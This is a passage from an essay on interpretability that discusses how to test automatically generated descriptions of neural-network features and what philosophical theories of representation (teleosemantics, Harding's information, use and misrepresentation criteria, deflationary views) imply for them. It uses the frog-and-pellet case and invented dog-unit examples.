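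Chen proposes treating a score as evidence only if it beats every one of a chosen set of rules that ignore the description, and loses that advantage when the description is swapped for another feature's. Descriptions can make a real difference to a score. On snippets cut to remove clues about where the feature fires, one model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it was given the right description and at 0.013 when it was given a wrong one.

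Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's version of fuzzing has a simpler flaw. As they define it, the system highlights random words in texts that activate the feature, asks a language model whether those words caused the activation, and scores the description by the share of "yes" answers. A model that always answered "yes" would give every description a perfect score.

### When the system marks its own work

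The system put its original description of the French feature to a real test, because it wrote prompts from that description before seeing how they would affect the feature. It tested the revisions the same way, with separate prompts for each. But when the system keeps the highest-scoring description, that description may have scored highest by luck, so it needs another test on fresh prompts.

Researchers should also test rival descriptions on the same prompts. When the prompts are generated from the description being tested, they can be easy, especially if the description is vague, and a slight change in its wording can make them hard.

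Liu and colleagues' system saves lessons from revisions that worked. These raised its pass rate on new features from 58% to 92%, which shows that the lessons help with features they didn't come from. But the system can revise each new description for up to ten rounds, using the same scores that decide whether it passes, so a pass is weaker evidence for the description than for the method. Agreement with a human expert's description isn't a safe substitute for testing on new prompts either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that a system may have memorised the expert's analysis, and that the analysis may be subjective or incomplete.

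For the French feature, a researcher could keep the winning description fixed and test it on new French and English sentences, some formal and some informal, half about technology and half about cooking. If a formal French recipe activates the feature as strongly as a casual French complaint about a broken printer, "French" is the better description, and the other details only fit the original examples.

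## Does the way a system uses a state settle what it represents?

If a feature fires only on French, the language model might use it to choose the language of its reply rather than to recognise French, or later layers might ignore it. Many philosophers and some AI researchers therefore look at what the rest of the system does with a state. They propose that a redescription is right if it names the property the system relies on when it uses the state.

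People can agree on how an animal uses a state and still disagree about what the state represents, as in the much-discussed example of a frog catching flies. The proposal that use settles representation is still attractive because a researcher can't choose what a system relies on.

### The frog and the pellet

When something small and dark moves past a frog, cells in a part of its brain called the optic tectum respond, and the frog snaps at it. In a pond, most small dark moving things are insects that a frog can eat, and many of them are flies. "Fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" therefore all fit the cells' activity well. The descriptions differ in less usual cases:

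| In front of the frog | Cells respond? | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fly in flight | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
| A small dark moth | Yes | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A poisonous fly | Yes | Right | Wrong | Right |
| A pellet that someone has thrown | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| A dead fly on a leaf | No | A miss | A miss | Right |

Watching the frog doesn't settle what its state represents, because it snaps at the pellet just as it snaps at the fly. Baker and colleagues discuss studies in which frogs reportedly kept attacking when real worms were replaced with cardboard cut-outs that had the same general shape and movement. This suggests that frogs detect prey by features that worms and the cut-outs share, unless cardboard triggers some unusual mechanism. But it doesn't show whether a frog that attacks cardboard is making a mistake.

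Millikan and Karen Neander both defend teleosemantics, but they apply it to different parts of the frog. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that Neander emphasises the system that produces a representation, while Millikan emphasises the *consumer*, the system that uses it.

On Millikan's approach, the consumer is whatever makes the frog snap and swallow. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it got them something nourishing, which could be a moth as well as a fly, but not a pellet. So the cells represent food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

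On Neander's approach, the producer is the visual system. Natural selection favoured frogs whose cells responded to things that looked and moved a certain way, because such things were usually edible. The cells can detect nourishment only through appearance and movement, so they represent a small dark moving thing. The frog has seen the pellet correctly, even though snapping at it does no good. This removes some errors, as Green complained that Hill's theory does, but the cells would still be wrong if a scientist stimulated them with nothing in view.

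Neander's and Millikan's accounts draw on the same evolutionary history. Snapping benefited frogs because it got them food, and frogs picked their targets by responding to small, dark, moving things, but the history doesn't settle which of these facts determines what the cells represent. Suppose a biologist labels the cells "food" and then sees the frog snap at a pellet. Neander would change the label, while Millikan would keep it and count the snap as an error. Baker and colleagues report that the debate continues.

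### Networks without ancestors

A neural network has no evolutionary history, so this kind of theory applies to it only if something else can give its states content. Landau and Keren discuss the problem through Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact copy of a human being that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Swampman has the right internal organisation but no past, so on the classical theories its states represent nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts this for the first moments of Swampman's existence, but holds that its states can acquire content as it learns which responses succeed. On that view, training can give a network's states content, as evolution did for the frog's.

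*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, applies the idea to activations. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, because only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, if training shaped an activation to occur when horses are present, the activation represents horses, even if a cow at night sometimes sets it off. Researchers would then have to study what training rewarded as well as what the activation does now. But training, like evolution, can leave open which of two things is represented, for example if the labels "horse" and "animal with a mane" always apply to the same training pictures.

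A commenter on the dialogue proposes ignoring history and looking at the predictions a state leads to. If the "horse" state makes an observer confidently expect to see a horse when someone turns on a torch, and the torch shows a cow, the observer was wrong. If the observer expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal confidence, "horse or cow at night" may be an accurate description of the state. These expectations are the same kind of evidence as Mendelovici's Moon inference, and they are better evidence than a good fit because they can count against a description. The test doesn't help with a state that leads to no further expectations, which would include the state of the frog's cells if they only trigger a snap.

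### Harding's three criteria

Harding doesn't take sides between Millikan and Neander. She collects three criteria that philosophers widely accept and proposes a way to test each of them in a network that performs a task. A task here is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. A component's activations represent a property if they meet these criteria:

- *Information.* The activations carry information about the property.
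- *Use.* The network uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation.* An activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A probe tests for information. Let H(*Z*) be the uncertainty about a property *Z* before anyone looks at the activation *h*, and H(*Z* | *h*) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information is the difference:

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*)

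A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly its probabilities fit the labels, can't be lower than H(*Z* | *h*), the uncertainty about a property *Z* that remains once the activations *h* are known. A low loss therefore guarantees that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information about *Z*. If *Z* has two equally common values, H(*Z*) is 1 bit, and an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it.

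To test for use, the researcher edits an activation so that it carries less information about the property and checks whether the output gets worse. Because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activation, Harding has the researcher fit several good probes, of kinds that those layers could plausibly compute, and requires the edit to make all of them less certain. Under a *control condition*, probes for every other property must also give nearly the same answers as before the edit.

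To test for misrepresentation, a researcher edits the activation to move the probes' outputs towards the true answer, again without disturbing other properties. If the model's output improves, the activation had misrepresented the property. In Harding's example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the researcher suspects that it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT is then more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the suspicion was right.

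The same test could be tried on the dog unit. Suppose the unit fires on a wolf and the network outputs "dog", but turning the unit down changes the output to "wolf". This suggests that the unit misrepresented the wolf as a dog, but it might have correctly represented a dog-like shape that later layers misclassified. The control condition guards against confusing the two. If turning the unit down also changes what a probe for dog-like shape predicts, the edit hasn't isolated "dog". The result also depends on the task, since the same firing might be a success if the network's job were to sort animals by outline.

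Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that misrepresentation belongs on the list with information and use. Those two help determine what a state represents, whereas the possibility of misrepresentation seems to him to be a test that a theory of content has to pass. The frog example supports this view. The frog can be wrong about flies, food or small dark moving things, so requiring that it can be wrong only excludes theories on which it never could be, and doesn't favour any of the three.

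Harding's test for misrepresentation is more informative than the bare criterion, because it can give different results for different properties. But those results depend on how the rest of the network responds, which is evidence about use. The disagreement is small anyway, since Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory and says they do little to make content determinate.

### Removing a direction

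One way to test whether a network uses a property is *iterative null-space projection*. The researcher fits a linear probe for the property and removes from every activation the part that the probe relies on. The researcher repeats this with new probes on what is left until linear probes can no longer predict the property. If the network then performs worse, it seems to have been using the property.

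Harding objects that there is no reason to expect this method to meet the control condition. A small invented example shows why. Take an activation of two numbers, (2, 1). A probe for the property of interest reads only the first number. A probe for some other property gives the numbers weights of 0.6 and 0.8, so its score is

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0

Removing the component that the first probe reads leaves (0, 1), and the other probe's score falls to 0.8. If the output then gets worse, the loss of either property could be responsible. Only perpendicular directions avoid this problem, and the properties can't all have perpendicular directions if there are more properties than numbers in the activation.

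The method also removes all the information about the property that a linear probe can decode, although Harding's test for use requires only a reduction. A nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property. Williams and colleagues read Harding as showing that the method can't separate a proposed content from its confounds. Harding grants that it still gives coarse evidence about use. It can show that something in the removed directions matters to the network, but not which description of it is right.

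Harding suggests searching for an edit that changes one property while penalizing any change in the outputs of probes for other properties. This is an improvement, but it protects only the properties included in the penalty. She recommends including many, since an unnecessary one does little harm, and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size.

### What an intervention adds

Baker and colleagues give an example in which correlation isn't enough. An animal watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many of its neurons may carry information about the direction of single dots or small groups, but perhaps only some of them affect the judgement. Scientists have changed monkeys' decisions by intervening on brain area MT, which is evidence that the monkeys use the activity there.

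An intervention's further effects can also help narrow a description. Chalmers discusses research in which an edit made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the edit had changed more than one stock phrase. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "Eiffel Tower". The description "the model now represents the tower as being in Rome" therefore predicts too much. The edit may have changed only what the model says once someone has mentioned the tower.

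Interventions can also mislead. Harding warns that an edit may push an activation far from any value a real input produces. Later layers may then behave strangely, and this effect can grow with the number of layers. A worse output in that case doesn't show that the network normally uses the property. An edit may also seem to have little effect even when the network does use the property, because other parts of the network compensate.

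Researchers can avoid unnatural activations by copying an activation from a second real input that differs from the original only in the property of interest. They then have to assume that the network represented the property correctly on the second input and otherwise treated the two inputs alike, which are strong assumptions when the network's representations are in question.

Even a modest edit can accidentally change a second property. In another of Harding's examples, BERT has to complete "The man with the children … at us" with "waves" or "wave". A researcher thinks that BERT uses the grammatical number of the nouns and edits the activation to reduce that information. As the researcher predicted, BERT now assigns the two verbs about equal probability. But the edit may also have scrambled the information about sentence structure, so the result may have occurred because BERT can't identify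 which noun is the subject, rather than because it has less information about number.

### Fur, shape and statues

Suppose that one layer of an invented network contains a number *s* for dog-like shape and a number *f* for fur, each 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Nearly every dog-shaped animal in the researcher's pictures is furry, so correlations barely distinguish the two. Unknown to the researcher, the later layers compute

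log-odds of answering "dog" = 4*s* + 0.2*f* − 2

The researcher edits the activation for a picture of a dog:

| Edit | *s* | *f* | Chance of answering "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Remove fur | 1 | 0 | 88% |
| Remove dog-like shape | 0 | 1 | 14% |

These results clearly favour "dog-like shape" as the property the network relies on. The intervention works because the layer stores shape and fur separately, so an edit can change one without changing the other.

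Now suppose that the layer has only one relevant number, *u*, and the candidates are "dog" and "dog-like shape". The log-odds are 4*u* − 2, so lowering *u* from 1 to 0 reduces the chance of answering "dog" from 88% to 12%. Someone who favours "dog" will say that the edit removed the information that there was a dog. Someone who favours "dog-like shape" will say that it removed the information about shape. Any edit to *u* changes both, and the control condition can't be met. (Edits to Othello-GPT couldn't separate colour from ownership for the same reason.)

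Testing the unit on new pictures helps only up to a point. If *u* is also 1 for a statue of a dog, "dog-like shape" fits better, but a supporter of "dog" can call the response to the statue an error, as Millikan does with the pellet. We can't choose between the two descriptions by recording when the unit fires and what its firing causes, unless something else determines what the unit is for.

### More than one right answer

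If use doesn't settle what a state represents, perhaps nothing else does. Harding says that if two properties go together in the training data and no edit can change one without the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. If the unit's content is indeterminate between "dog" and "dog-like shape", there is no fact about whether it is right about the statue, whereas with the disjunctive content "dog or dog-shaped thing" it would be right. Chalmers thinks that theories based on use often leave indeterminacies, and notes that philosophers increasingly combine use with information. But information and use together still left the single number *u* with two descriptions.

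Baker and colleagues suggest another reason why there may be several answers. What a state represents can depend on its user, meaning the process that uses the state to perform some task. When a baby cries, the state behind the crying may represent discomfort for the baby. Considered as part of a system that includes the parents, the same state represents a need for help. One could treat the frog the same way. The part of its brain that aims the tongue needs to locate a small moving thing, while the frog as a whole needs food, so "small dark moving thing" and "food" would both be right, for different users.

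Other recent papers also tie content to tasks and explanations. Landau and Keren question whether it makes sense to assess what a model represents apart from any specific task. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true division into parts, and would judge each proposed division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

*Deflationary* views go further. The philosopher Frances Egan holds that talk of content is a *gloss* on a scientific theory, not part of it. As Richmond explains in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, the theory proper describes brain activity without mentioning representation, and the gloss helps scientists communicate and connect the mathematics with the abilities they want to explain. In the frog's case, the theory would describe which patterns of light activate the cells and how the cells control the tongue.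 Adding "and so the frog detects food" would connect this to the frog's ability to feed itself. Changing "food" to "small dark moving thing" would change the gloss but not the theory.

Richmond's own view is similar. He asks what neuroscientists use the notion of representation for, rather than what representation is. Someone who finds a strange computer on a beach might think of its electrical states as 1s and 0s, because arithmetic is then a good model of how the machine works. Similarly, neuroscientists who say that a brain area represents faces are using a relation in the outside world, between how things look and whether they are faces, to model what happens in the brain. On his view, they should choose whichever description gives the best models.

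This doesn't make every description equally good. *Place cells* in the hippocampus respond when an animal is in a particular location, but their activity also correlates with the direction in which a mouse is about to turn. Richmond explains that mice tend to move to one side as they prepare to turn, so their intended direction correlates with their location. "Location" therefore accounts for both correlations and is the better description. More generally, he prefers descriptions that fit with what else scientists know about an animal's behaviour and brain, and that need fewer simplifications or achieve more with them.

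### "Ad hoc" without a fact about content

If Egan or Richmond is right, there may be no further fact about whether a unit was "really" tracking dog-like shape all along. But a redescription can still be ad hoc if it removes mismatches without improving our model of the system. The description "dog, or one of these forty wolves" doesn't help predict what the unit will do next or explain how it works. "Location" isn't ad hoc in this sense, because the way mice move gives a reason for it. This is close to Schindler's requirement that the reasons for a hypothesis come from well-supported theories.

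Richmond's approach could make it too easy to dismiss errors. He allows scientists to leave some misrepresentations out of a model, much as a mineralogist sets aside imperfect crystals. A researcher who wants to keep the label "dog" might likewise set aside 40 wolves. Richmond would probably reply that it depends on the errors. A face-recognition model can ignore mistakes that people make because they are bored or tired, but seeing faces in electrical sockets is a systematic error that reveals something about how the brain works. If the 40 wolves are the ones that look most like dogs, they also form a systematic pattern, and a good model has to include them whether or not the researcher calls them errors.

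Deflationary views also allow different descriptions for different purposes. A biologist can use "small dark moving thing" to predict what a frog will snap at and "food" to explain why frogs snap at all. But if the biologist predicts that a frog will snap only at food, and it snaps at an inedible pellet, the prediction has failed. It would be ad hoc to reply that "food" was only ever meant to explain why snapping evolved.
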